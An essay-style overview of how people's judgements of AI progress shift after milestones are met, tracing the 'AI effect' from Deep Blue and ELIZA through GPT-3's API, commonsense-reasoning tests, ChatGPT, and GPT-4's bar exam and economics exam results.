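# Moving goalposts in public judgements of AI progress, from GPT-3's API to GPT-5 and after

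## What moving the goalposts means, and its history before language models

In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. People had long treated chess as a proxy for thinking, but after a machine won, chess "suddenly became less important in the intelligence discussion", according to *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, a November 2025 article in Scientific American. When machines later passed other tests, people often reacted the same way, deciding that the achievement meant less than they had thought and looking to a harder test.

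Moving the goalposts means changing the standard for success after someone has met it. The phrase is usually an accusation, but the change may be fair, because a test can turn out to have been a bad one. The AI effect is a special case, the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The psychologists Santoro and Monin have since used the same name for a narrower finding about which traits people call essential to being human. A milestone is a stated task, test or release that people treat as a mark of progress before anyone reaches it.

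Proving that someone moved the goalposts requires two statements from the same person or group, one from before the AI succeeded and one from after. If one critic said in 1970 that chess needs intelligence and a different critic said in 1997 that it does not, neither has moved the goalposts.

### Four changes under one name

Someone who used to think that good chess takes intelligence, and now thinks it takes only calculation, has changed what they count as intelligence. Replacing a test is a smaller step, because the person keeps the same idea of intelligence and gives up one way of measuring it. This typically happens after a machine has succeeded in a way that nobody had in mind when they chose the test.

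Often people just lose interest, without any argument. A notebook page titled *Artificial Intelligence* lists chess, planning and scheduling as topics that once belonged to AI and became "just part of computing". People now rely on their phones every day to plan complicated routes, without thinking of the phones as having minds.

Another standard is what a customer expects of a product. Kasparov has pointed out that a smartphone chess app can now be stronger than Deep Blue, the machine that beat him when he was world champion. A buyer could reasonably complain about an app that played only as well as Deep Blue, and the complaint would have nothing to do with what intelligence is.

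These changes need different kinds of support. Redefining intelligence requires an argument about what intelligence is, while replacing a test requires evidence that a machine can pass the old test without the ability it was meant to measure. Losing interest isn't a claim, so it can't be mistaken, but it can leave people badly informed about what machines do. People whose expectations have risen have good reason to buy a different product, but that gives them little reason to think the technology has stopped improving.

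### The saying and its many authors

The best-known statement of the AI effect comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler. In his *CV*, Tesler writes that he said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet" in about 1970, and that people misquote him as saying that artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter printed the latter version in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* in 1979.

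Hofstadter's version is about the name of a research field, while Tesler's is about the concept of intelligence. Tesler attributed the pattern he described to human pride. Many people, he said, define humanity partly by an intelligence they believe is unique to humans, so they don't count anything a machine or an animal can do as intelligence.

Most of the other early versions are about the field of AI. *Quote*, a history of the saying by the quotation researcher O'Toole (2024), starts in 1971, when Donald Michie credited Bertram Raphael with describing AI as a collective name for problems that nobody yet knew how to solve properly by computer. An anonymous version, "If it works, it isn't AI", was circulating by 1984. O'Toole gives the example of symbolic mathematics. Early AI researchers wanted programs that could factor polynomials, integrate and differentiate. They made such good progress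 that the work moved out of AI and into the study of algorithms, which could happen without anyone changing their mind about intelligence.

The AI historian Pamela McCorduck wrote in 1979 that a chorus of critics answered each AI success, such as playing good checkers, by saying "that's not thinking". The Daily Omnivore's *AI Effect* (2013) reproduces that remark and also describes what she called an "odd paradox": other fields absorb AI's practical successes, leaving AI researchers with only the unsolved problems.

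John McCarthy, who gave the field its name, supposedly complained that as soon as something works, no one calls it AI any more. The evidence that he said this is weaker than its fame suggests. In the 2011 obituary *John McCarthy*, Meyer, a former student, reports hearing him say it, and O'Toole found no earlier source. Several well-known books on AI repeat the line, all citing the same 2012 article. Meyer's example is garbage collection, the automatic recovery of memory that a program no longer needs, which was once considered advanced AI and is now just an algorithm that keeps a phone from freezing.

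The roboticist Rodney Brooks told *Wired* magazine in 2002 that each time researchers figure out a piece of intelligence, "it stops being magical" and people call it just a computation. On his account, explaining how a machine works makes it less impressive, so a machine that nobody understood would still seem magical.

These remarks are modest evidence. They come mostly from people in or close to the field, who had reason to want more credit, and none of these people counted cases. The remarks do show that the complaint is more than fifty years old. O'Toole suggests that the habit of withholding the label from solved problems may be obsolete, which seems correct, since companies now put "AI" on almost anything. That change doesn't affect Tesler's point, which is about intelligence rather than the label.

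### Chess

Chess is the best early case because some of the people involved had written down their views beforehand. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. He thought that any programs that could would be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people, and that one might decline a game because it was bored with chess and preferred to talk about poetry.

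Deep Blue had no such preferences. A 2013 profile of Hofstadter, excerpted in The Dish's *An Architect of A.I* (2013), describes how it chose its moves. For each legal move, the machine searched through the opponent's possible replies, its own replies to those, and so on for six or more steps. A fast formula scored each resulting position, and the machine played the move that led to the best score. It could evaluate up to 330 million positions a second.

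A rough count shows why this works for chess. With about 40 legal moves in a position, searching every line of play six steps ahead means checking 40⁶ lines, or about 4.1 billion. At 330 million a second, that takes about twelve seconds. Go, a board game, has up to 361 possible moves in a position, so the same search could involve as many as 361⁶ lines and take the same machine up to about 78 days.

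Davis wrote *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* after an earlier version of Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996, and already considered Hofstadter's prediction "thoroughly disproved". The program could produce extraordinarily good moves but could not answer elementary questions about chess, such as what checkmate is or whether a bishop now on a black square will ever stand on a white one.

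Davis nevertheless thought Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense. He argued that real reasoners can step outside a game and think about it, and that Kasparov had won by doing so. He added that the point would hold even if the next program beat the human, which it did in 1997. A chess match therefore can't test his claim, because he counted Kasparov's win as support but would not have counted a loss as evidence against it.

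What should Hofstadter have concluded from the 1997 result? He could not go on believing all of the following: that a program needs general intelligence to beat anyone at chess, that Deep Blue could beat anyone, and that Deep Blue had no general intelligence. The match had made it very hard to deny the machine's strength, and its inability to do anything else was plain. The premise about chess had to go. By 2013 Hofstadter's verdict was "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" Set beside the passage from 1979, this is a moved goalpost with a before and an after in writing. It is also a valid inference from what the match had shown, and an instance of what the writer Newman has argued more generally, that hard problems reveal themselves gradually. It would have been an evasion only if Hofstadter had denied ever expecting anything else. (He is, besides, one of the people who describe the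 AI effect: Scientific American credits him with the argument that people redraw the border of "real intelligence" to preserve human distinction.)

McCarthy, by contrast, does not seem to have moved the goalposts. Although he was behind the complaint about the AI effect, he criticised computer chess after Deep Blue won. *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997), a book review published in *Science* the month after the match, called the victory the culmination of a 22-year engineering effort and a major sporting event, but said that the fixation on tournaments had come "at scientific cost". The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly on which geneticists experiment. McCarthy replied that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race.

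McCarthy argued that a chess program could win without three mechanisms that harder problems require, so its success had taught researchers little about those problems. The first is considering only a few promising moves, as human players do. Early programs also did this, but they sometimes threw out good moves, and from about 1969 programmers relied on computing power to examine every move. The second is recognising that a move resembles one that failed in a parallel position, and setting it aside. An early Soviet program could do this, but programmers abandoned that too. The third is dividing the board into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, and analysing them somewhat separately. McCarthy asked readers to imagine chess on a board 8 squares by 32. He thought humans would play almost as well as before, but existing kinds of program would be unable to search deeply.

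McCarthy was arguing for replacing the test, and he proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation, perhaps one second a move on identical machines. He had raised the same objection before IBM's victory, in McCarthy (1989), a draft from the year in which, by his account, the program Deep Thought first beat a grandmaster. He noted there that the machine had done millions of times as much computation as its opponent. In 1968 he had bet the chess player David Levy that a computer would beat Levy within ten years, and he lost. That looks awkward for him, but the bet was about when a machine would win and left open what the win would show about intelligence.

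Other critics had worse reasons for dismissing Deep Blue's victory. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had told his students in 1996 that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admitted the mistake and criticised those who were "rushing to assure us" that the victory meant nothing. He agreed that Deep Blue was not really intelligent, because it was so narrow that it could not recognise a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. But he rejected the argument that it could not be intelligent because it searched "blindly". Any real explanation of intelligence, he pointed out, will explain it by smaller operations that are not themselves intelligent, just as no single neuron is. If a grandmaster's skill comes largely from comparing a position with 10,000 that he has studied, we call the result insight because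 he is unaware of the comparison, though the same process would look laborious in a computer.

This is the best answer to the reaction that Brooks described. If explaining how a machine works were enough to disqualify it, no machine that anyone understood could count as intelligent. The criticism doesn't apply to McCarthy, who objected that Deep Blue did without methods that other problems demand, not that it computed. He was partly right about Go. Between 2015 and 2017, AlphaGo beat the world's best players with the help of a neural network that picked out promising moves to search, a form of the pruning that McCarthy had said Go would require.

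### The ELIZA effect

People also make the opposite mistake. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations by following simple rules. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026), a survey by a linguist and severe critic of the AI industry, describes these rules. Some swapped "you" and "I" and added a stock phrase, so if a user complained that ELIZA hated them, it asked why they thought so. Others responded to keywords, so "everybody" could prompt the reply "Who in particular are you thinking of?" In its most famous version, ELIZA played a psychotherapist of the school that mostly repeats patients' statements back to them, a role that needs almost no knowledge of the world.

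Weizenbaum assumed that anyone who saw the rules would realise that the program understood nothing. His secretary nonetheless asked him to leave the room while she used it, and psychologists talked excitedly about using it to widen access to therapy. The ELIZA effect, the tendency to read understanding into programs that produce fluent language, takes its name from such reactions. They are anecdotes, and Weizenbaum's daughter has suggested that the secretary may have wanted somewhere to express her feelings more than she believed the program was listening. Still, they count against a simple reading of Brooks, because the program continued to impress people even though an explanation of how it worked was available.

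Bender thinks this happens because people make sense of words by imagining what a writer with certain knowledge and beliefs must have meant. This works well for human writing, but people also do it when there is no writer. She holds that today's chatbots, though far more complex, also only manipulate the form of language. Many researchers dispute this, but her explanation of how people read does not depend on who is right.

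The ELIZA effect makes it harder to tell whether someone has moved the goalposts. A person who is amazed by a program in its first week and unimpressed six months later may have raised their standard because the program met it, or may have been wrong to be amazed and corrected the mistake through longer use. Their opinion falls in both cases, so only checking what the program can do will distinguish them.

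### Models, benchmarks, versions and APIs

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next. It writes whole replies by repeating this step. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of text, adjusting the numbers inside the program until its predictions fit that text. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a product that a company builds around a model.

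Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A chess tournament is close to being a benchmark. Bender objects that claims about a model's general capabilities extrapolate from results on a finite set of tasks. McCarthy similarly doubted that winning chess tournaments showed what it seemed to.

Most people judge a model that runs on a company's servers. They reach it through the company's product or through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send it requests. The company therefore decides which version of the model answers. A version is the model as it stands at one release, and several versions can share a name. The Deep Blue that lost in 1996 and the Deep Blue that won in 1997 were different versions, so a critic could think more of the later one without changing standards. A frozen model is a version that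 stays the same after release. If opinion of it falls, the cause must lie with the people judging it, the tasks they try or the rivals they compare it with.

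## GPT-3 and access through an API, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 on 28 May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. Users could often get it to do a new task just by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, the text that the model continues.

*Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), by the essayist Gwern, who favours building ever larger models, recalls that many researchers first scoffed at how much it cost to train such a large model for moderate gains on benchmarks. Half a year later, he writes, researchers were hurrying to say they had predicted GPT-3's success all along. By 2022, in his account, they found it boring because a bigger model trained on more data would obviously do better. If the same people held all three opinions, they moved the goalposts twice in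 two years. Gwern doesn't name them, though, so we can learn about the field's mood from his account but little about any one person's standards.

### From private beta to open sign-up

Soon after the paper, OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API in a private beta, choosing whom to admit from those who applied. OpenAI said it was selling access instead of releasing the model because sales would help pay for research, few organisations could afford to run such a large model, and it could cut off anyone who used the model for harassment or spam. A separate programme for academic researchers had tens of thousands of applicants and very few places.

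The excitement came in July, as more people got access and posted what the model had written for them. One San Francisco developer tweeted that playing with GPT-3 "feels like seeing the future", which MIT Technology Review said summed up the reaction on social media that week. The magazine's own verdict was in its headline, *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* (2020). In *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*, the philosopher Annette Zimmermann wrote that parts of the technology community hoped and feared that the model was a step towards human-like artificial general intelligence (AGI). She counted OpenAI's own chief executive, Sam Altman, among those who took a different view.

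Some early users also warned about the samples. People shared the best ones, often without the prompt or the failed attempts. A posted sample shows that a model can produce such output at least once. If users post only the successes, a model that succeeds once in ten tries can look as good as one that succeeds nine times in ten.

Anyone with access to GPT-3 could find out what kind of model it was. Kevin Lacker, an early tester, asked it what number comes before a million, and it answered nine hundred thousand and ninety-nine, according to Mind Matters (2020). By contrast, outsiders could not try Google's language model LaMDA, which a senior Google researcher had praised in public. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, reports that its writer twice asked the Google team in public for unedited output and got no reply. Public access is therefore a milestone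 of its own, because it lets people check what others say about a model, even though it doesn't make the model more capable.

The waiting list ended on 18 November 2021, when OpenAI (2021) announced that developers in supported countries could sign up and start at once. It said that tens of thousands of developers were already using its models. Two trade publications covered the change the same day, SiliconANGLE in *OpenAI makes GPT-3 more broadly available to developers* (2021) and VentureBeat in *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*. The general press may also have covered it. Even people who cared about access seem to have been slow to use it. The computer scientist Ernest Davis had complained in 2020 that OpenAI would not give him access, but the tests in his *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022) begin on 25 May 2022, six months after the opening.

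### The questions of August 2020

Davis had objected in the 1990s that Deep Blue could not answer elementary questions about chess. In August 2020 he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked GPT-3 elementary questions about everyday life. In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), an article for MIT Technology Review, they accused OpenAI of a serious breach of scientific ethics for putting off their repeated requests for access while giving the media access. In *What does it mean when an AI fails*, Marcus later quoted the reply from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, who promised them special priority but said it would take time. No invitation came. OpenAI was turning away so many researchers that it may not have singled these two out. Still, a company that gives journalists access before critics influences which outputs the public sees.

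A colleague with access, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests for them. Most of the prompts described an ordinary situation and stopped where a sensible reader would know how to continue. In one, a thirsty person with a cold absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, the host of a dinner party has to get a table through a doorway too narrow for it, and GPT-3 had the host cut the door in half and remove the top. In a third, GPT-3 had a lawyer with stained trousers go to court in a bathing suit.

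Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 wrote fluent English with hardly any sense of how the words related to the world, so nobody could trust what it wrote. They knew that rewording a question could help. GPT-3 answered correctly when they turned the juice question into a choice between a dangerous mixture and a safe one, but a user can't know in advance which wording will work.

Marcus and Davis published all their results in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020). They ran 157 tests on about 80 distinct prompts, trying nearly every prompt at two settings of "temperature", which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, and called these totals "essentially meaningless". They were right, because they had first tried the questions on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on some version of GPT-3, and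 had dropped every question the game answered reasonably, without keeping count.

The full results also show how much the article's impression of GPT-3 depended on which answers it printed. The sawn door came from the run at temperature zero. At the other setting, GPT-3 had the host take the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. For a prompt about someone who stirs lemonade with a cigarette, the article printed the answer from the higher setting, which drifted into the founding of the Cremation Association of North America, although the answer at zero had been acceptable. Marcus and Davis had printed some of GPT-3's worst outputs, much as enthusiasts had been sharing its best, but they also published the rest.

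Their claim that GPT-3 was unreliable still holds, because the model suggested a sensible way to move the table at one setting and sawing up the door at another. These mixed results are weaker support for the claim that it understood nothing at all.

### The same questions on later models

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried the questions again. He had just made a bet about image generators, and in *My Bet* he explained his confidence by describing a cycle. A company releases an impressive AI, and somebody, usually Marcus, shows that it fails at trivial tasks and argues that those tasks need true intelligence. A bigger model of the same sort then succeeds at those tasks, and the critics find slightly harder ones and make the same argument. Alexander was accusing the critics of moving the goalposts, and he backed the accusation with a test.

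Alexander used a newer version of GPT-3. Marcus had published a list of GPT-2's failures in January 2020, and the newer model got five to seven of nine prompts from that list right, depending on how strict the marking is. It also got four clearly right out of six prompts that the earlier version had failed in the GPT-3 article. Alexander gave half a mark for the lawyer prompt, where the model's lawyer still wore the bathing suit but now had an explanation for the court. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* describes an earlier attempt at the GPT-2 questions, in which GPT-3 answered all of them well when the prompt presented them as questions to the physicist Stephen Hawking.

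Davis and Marcus (2022) responded by running their whole set on the newer model. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* reports 40 successes in 80 tests, or 50%, compared with 45% in 2020. Davis and Marcus pointed out that Alexander had retested only questions that GPT-3 had failed, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. In 2020 GPT-3 correctly answered that seven frogs remain on a log if two of six leave and three join, but in 2022 it answered five.

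If GPT-3 had not improved and got each question right half the time, at random, someone who retested six of its failures would still see four or more correct answers in about a third of such attempts. Chance probably explains less than that, because real questions differ in difficulty and the hard ones would tend to stay wrong, but six questions are too few to settle much.

The rise from 45% to 50% in the full re-run could easily be chance with so few questions, and Davis and Marcus marked the answers themselves, with their own thesis at stake. They marked strictly. One answer about a diner with no spoon was "fine except for the suggestion that you ask for a fork", but they counted it as a failure, the same as the answer that suggested sawing a door. They also wrote that the newer model gave far fewer bizarre answers and mostly kept to the subject, but the totals don't show this improvement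 because minor and serious errors counted equally.

Outsiders also had trouble knowing what they were testing. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* describes how another sceptic, Gary Smith, asked GPT-3 four times in January 2022 whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with your eyes closed. He got conflicting answers. In March he asked twice and got the same sensible answer both times, and he suspected that about 40 contractors were correcting GPT-3's mistakes by hand. OpenAI denied it, and Smith accepted that he had been wrong. The contractors had written examples for a further round of training, which produced a version called InstructGPT. An unannounced update or ordinary randomness could explain what Smith saw. Outsiders using an API can't confidently compare results over time unless the company tells them which version is answering.

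After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a reader of Alexander's post tried all 15 of its prompts on the model. GPT-4 answered every one correctly, according to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023).

| Questions | Model | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 80 prompts, 157 tests | GPT-3, August 2020 | Marcus and Davis | 71 successes, 70 failures, 16 flawed |
| 9 that GPT-2 had failed | GPT-3, 2022 version | *My Bet* | 5 to 7 right |
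| 6 that GPT-3 had failed in 2020 | GPT-3, 2022 version | *My Bet* | 4.5 right |
| 80 prompts from the 2020 set | GPT-3, June 2022 | Davis and Marcus | 40 successes, 32 failures, 8 flawed |
| Alexander's 9 and 6 together | GPT-4, 2023 | *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* | 15 right |

### What a corrected answer shows

Marcus had answered Alexander in June 2022, before GPT-4 came out. He agreed that any given question had become more likely to get a correct answer, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. He credited larger collections of text, which help a system that matches patterns, and saw no sign that the systems had gained an internal model of how the world works. Fixing the published errors proved nothing to him, because he and Davis could easily find new ones. He also denied having moved the goalposts, writing that they were all in *Rebooting AI*, a 2019 book that he and Davis finished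 before they had heard of GPT-2.

He offered to bet Alexander that within a day he and Davis would find "lots of examples" of GPT-4 failing at physical, temporal and causal reasoning, if OpenAI gave them unrestricted access and GPT-4 was basically the same kind of model with more data.

Alexander declined, because he also expected them to find many. He disputed that current failures implied a permanent limit. GPT-3 reasoned better than GPT-2, and he saw no sign in that progression that it would stop short of human ability. He had also tried Marcus's questions on a five-year-old, who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%, and he asked whether she had a model of the world.

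The proposed bet would have been a poor test of either view. Marcus's standard, by his account, stayed the same, but it does not measure how often a model fails. A model could improve from failing half of such questions to failing one in a hundred, and two experienced critics could still find plenty of failures in a day.

Alexander had already allowed in *My Bet* that a system can overcome particular failures without becoming intelligent. Someone could fix ELIZA so that it no longer treated a "hello" in the middle of an hour-long conversation as the start of a new one, he wrote, and it would still be nothing like intelligent. But he argued that if GPT models lack some ingredient of human intelligence, none of Marcus's examples of failure were evidence about it. That goes a little too far. A teacher learns something when a pupil can't add two and three, even though a correct answer might only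 show that the pupil had memorised it.

GPT-4 could plausibly have memorised the answers, because by 2023 the questions were well known and may have been in its training text. The web pages that printed GPT-3's wrong answers also gave correct ones. The 2020 article explains that the host should tip the table on its side or take off its legs, and Alexander's post includes the newer model's correct answers. One commenter on the re-run doubted that training on these pages would help, because of the wrong answers. OpenAI had not disclosed what GPT-4 was trained on, and Marcus complained that this left its successes unexplained.

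Fresh questions of the same kind would be a much better test. People who had not seen the model's answers could write a few hundred new situations about drinks, furniture and clothing, and keep them off the internet. They would put each question several times to each version of the model and to some human volunteers, and the markers would not know the source of each answer. If GPT-4 had only memorised the famous examples, its score would fall sharply on the new ones. Alexander checked each of his prompts against a similar one and found no sign that OpenAI had added answers by hand. A commenter reworded a couple of the questions for GPT-4 and got equally good results. Both checks are evidence against memorisation, but they were small and informal.

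Another commenter defended the critics by arguing that, because nobody has an exact account of human intelligence, the only way to show that a system falls short of it is to keep finding important abilities it lacks. On this view, it is reasonable to raise a new objection after a new model has met the old one. That seems right as a defence of saying "this is not AGI yet", but it doesn't support Marcus's larger conclusion in January 2020, when he called GPT-2's failures a clear sign that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. Within two and a half years, a larger model of the same basic kind, with some extra training on human feedback, no longer showed most of the failures that Alexander retested. The argument was still going in February 2025, when Benjamin Todd's *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* (2025) returned to the same questions.

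### ChatGPT

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use for free on a web page. Closely related models were already available through the API. When OpenAI ended the API's waiting list a year earlier, it listed models that were better at following instructions among the API's improvements. ChatGPT's own model reached the API only after the chatbot's release, as OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* shows.

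The public response was far greater than the response to the API. The linguistics blog post *Alexa down, ChatGPT up?* lists a sample of what it calls "voluminous coverage" of the successes and failures of language models, starting with an article by Marcus from 1 December. Salon's *AI chatbots learned to write before they could learn to think* (2023) reported in January that the internet "can't stop talking" about a chatbot that students were using to write their papers. The article calls the chatbot GPT-3, which developers had been using since 2020 and, for the previous fourteen months, had been able to sign up for without a wait.

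Gwern predicted in 2022 that the large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. In a later note to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he calls this his most important mistake. He writes that nobody inside or outside OpenAI had realised how popular "a somewhat improved InstructGPT" with a more convenient web page would be.

It is hard to say how much of the reaction to ChatGPT was due to convenience. The API already came with a web page, the Playground, where people could type a prompt without writing code. But the Playground was meant for developers, its free credit ran out, and it continued the user's text, whereas ChatGPT held a conversation. With ChatGPT, OpenAI changed all of this at once and also improved the model, so the effects can't be separated.

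Public excitement is a poor guide to when the technology advanced. Someone who first tried a language model in December 2022 saw more than two years of progress at once, and might well have expected surprises to continue at that rate for the next two years. A developer who had used the API since 2020 had seen the same progress in smaller steps. The two could have reacted very differently to ChatGPT while judging it by the same standard.

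## GPT-4: from alarm to complaints, 2023 to 2024

In January 2023, two months before OpenAI released GPT-4, Sam Altman told the newsletter StrictlyVC that "people are begging to be disappointed and they will be" (Lifeboat Foundation, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*, 2023). The rumours were mostly about size. According to Tech Monitor, many people predicted more than 100 trillion parameters, over 570 times as many as GPT-3. Altman said the model would be nothing like that.

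Someone who believed the rumour could have been disappointed by GPT-4 without changing their standards, because they had set them too high before the release. Altman also had a commercial reason to lower expectations before the launch, so his remark is weak evidence of what he thought of the model.

### The bar exam

OpenAI released GPT-4, which could take images as well as text, on 14 March 2023. Its best-known result was on the Uniform Bar Exam, which most US states use to license lawyers. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test-takers. The law professor Daniel Martin Katz and his colleagues had given it the exam, and it scored 297 out of 400, according to Fast Company Middle East. States set the pass mark between 260 and 272. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had scored in the 10th percentile, according to *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, an article from Katz's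 university, Illinois Tech.

A percentile is the share of test-takers who scored lower, so it depends on who else took the test. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that GPT-4 scores near the 90th percentile compared with people who took the Illinois exam in February. Many of them had failed in July, and they score well below the usual candidates. Tech Brew (2024) reports that GPT-4 was in the 69th percentile overall and around the 48th on the essays when compared with a July group. Compared with first-time test-takers, it fell to the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays, according to The Tech Tribune's *GPT-4 Did Not Score 90th Percentile on Bar Exam*. It fell further when compared with those who passed.

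Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* reports that Martínez told a legal education course that GPT-4's bar exam score should be compared with the scores of first-time takers, or of people who passed if the point is to compare it with actual lawyers. The second comparison seems right for a claim about lawyers. Katz's group rejected his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

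The dispute was mainly about the percentile. Martínez also doubted how the researchers had arrived at 297, but that score is a pass in every state that uses the exam, regardless of how other candidates did. People who had named "passes the bar exam" as a milestone before March 2023 therefore had to accept that GPT-4 had reached it, unless they rejected the score itself. If they had been impressed by "beats nine lawyers in ten", they had good reason to be less impressed a year later, and they would have been correcting a mistake about the result while keeping the same standard. Martínez himself called GPT-4's result "clearly an impressive leap" over GPT-3.5's in the 2023 draft of *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*.

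### "Sparks of AGI" and the alarm

The boldest claim about GPT-4 came from Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research, who had used an early version of the model before its release, published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* in March 2023. They argued that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete version of AGI. They used a definition of intelligence that a group of psychologists had signed in 1994, which describes it as a very general mental ability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience.

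Bubeck and colleagues made up their own tasks because GPT-4 might have seen benchmark questions in training. They asked it to draw a unicorn by writing code in a language for technical diagrams. They also asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, and GPT-4 suggested setting the eggs out in a grid on the book, with the laptop on top. They admitted this method was subjective and informal. They also listed things GPT-4 did badly, including planning ahead and learning from experience, which are both part of their definition of intelligence.

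Gary Marcus objected that outsiders could not check the paper, because OpenAI kept the training data secret and the public could not use the version that Microsoft had tested. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told the New York Times that the paper was an example of companies using the research paper format for publicity. Marcus's objection is more serious, because new questions protect against memorised answers only if they really are new, and readers could not check that without the training data. The paper is good evidence that some well-placed people were astonished in March 2023, but weaker evidence of how general GPT-4's abilities were.

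Others were alarmed. Later that month an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Yoshua Bengio, a founder of deep learning, signed it and told WNYC Studios that the abilities of ChatGPT and then GPT-4 had improved unexpectedly fast. On 1 May the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of the field, was leaving Google. The next day he told the BBC that GPT-4 knew far more than any person and could do simple reasoning, though less well than people (quoted in Fortune, 2023). He said chatbots were not yet more intelligent than humans, but "I think they soon may be."

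Both men were mainly worried about the rate of progress. Slower progress would have counted against Hinton's view, but a user noticing a year later that GPT-4 reasoned worse than a person did not, because Hinton had already said so himself.

### Caplan's bet

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University who often makes public bets, had bet against AI before GPT-4 came out. The Guardian summed up his record to that point in a headline, *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023). Late in 2022 his colleague Alex Tabarrok told him that AIs could already beat most of their economics students. Caplan predicted that ChatGPT would earn a C-, the grade he gives students who repeat slogans without understanding much. In January 2023 he gave it his latest midterm exam in labour economics, and it scored 31 out of 100, a D. He wrote in *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*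 that the result reinforced his suspicion that enthusiasts were picking out the best answers.

Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, then accepted a bet. By 30 January 2029, Caplan would give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choosing, allow it one attempt at each, and mark the answers as he would a student's. If it got an A or A- on at least five, Caplan would pay $500. Otherwise Barnett would lose the $500 he had paid in advance. Barnett could appeal to Tabarrok if he thought an exam or mark was unfair.

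Caplan explained in *AI Bet!* that he thought at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and that enthusiasm for AI looked to him more like "mass hysteria" than a sensible reaction. One reader replied that someone who relies on that figure will be right 95% of the time and will miss every transformative technology until it is obvious. This is a real weakness. A base rate is a reasonable place to start when you know nothing else about a technology, but you can't use it to identify the exceptions.

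Within three months, a reader ran GPT-4 on the same midterm, and it scored 73, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. On the question about a minimum wage eroded by inflation, the mark rose from 6 to 17 out of 20. On comparative advantage, which ChatGPT had confused with absolute advantage, it rose from 7 to 15. GPT-4 still got only 3 out of 10 on a question about licensing car mechanics, where Caplan said it had failed to apply basic supply and demand.

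In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that "Base rates have clearly failed me." He would not have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B three years later, and an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. If each of the six exams were an independent coin toss, that last forecast would have given the AI only a 7 in 64 chance, or about 11%, of winning the bet for Barnett. The real chance would be higher because one AI would sit all six exams, so its results would tend to go together. After seeing GPT-4's result on one exam, Caplan went from expecting to win to giving himself only a 10–15% chance, although he did not concede.

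Caplan had at first wondered whether GPT-4 had seen his answers. His January post had printed the exam questions with his own model answers, so both could have been in its training data, as could the questions that Marcus and Davis had made famous. Friends assured him that GPT-4 had no training data that recent, but he checked anyway, using the first exam from a course he had never taught before. GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class. He published the result on 3 April 2023 as *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, in which he compared himself to the apostle Thomas, who would not believe in the resurrection until he had touched the wounds.

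The test was small, with six questions, and Caplan knew that he was marking an AI. But he stood to lose $500 if AI did well, so any bias probably ran against GPT-4, and one commenter complained that he was taking marks off answers that disagreed with his politics. Barnett, who had money on the other side, had also marked GPT-4's answers to the old exam. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, he tried to imitate Caplan's strictness and reached the same grade.

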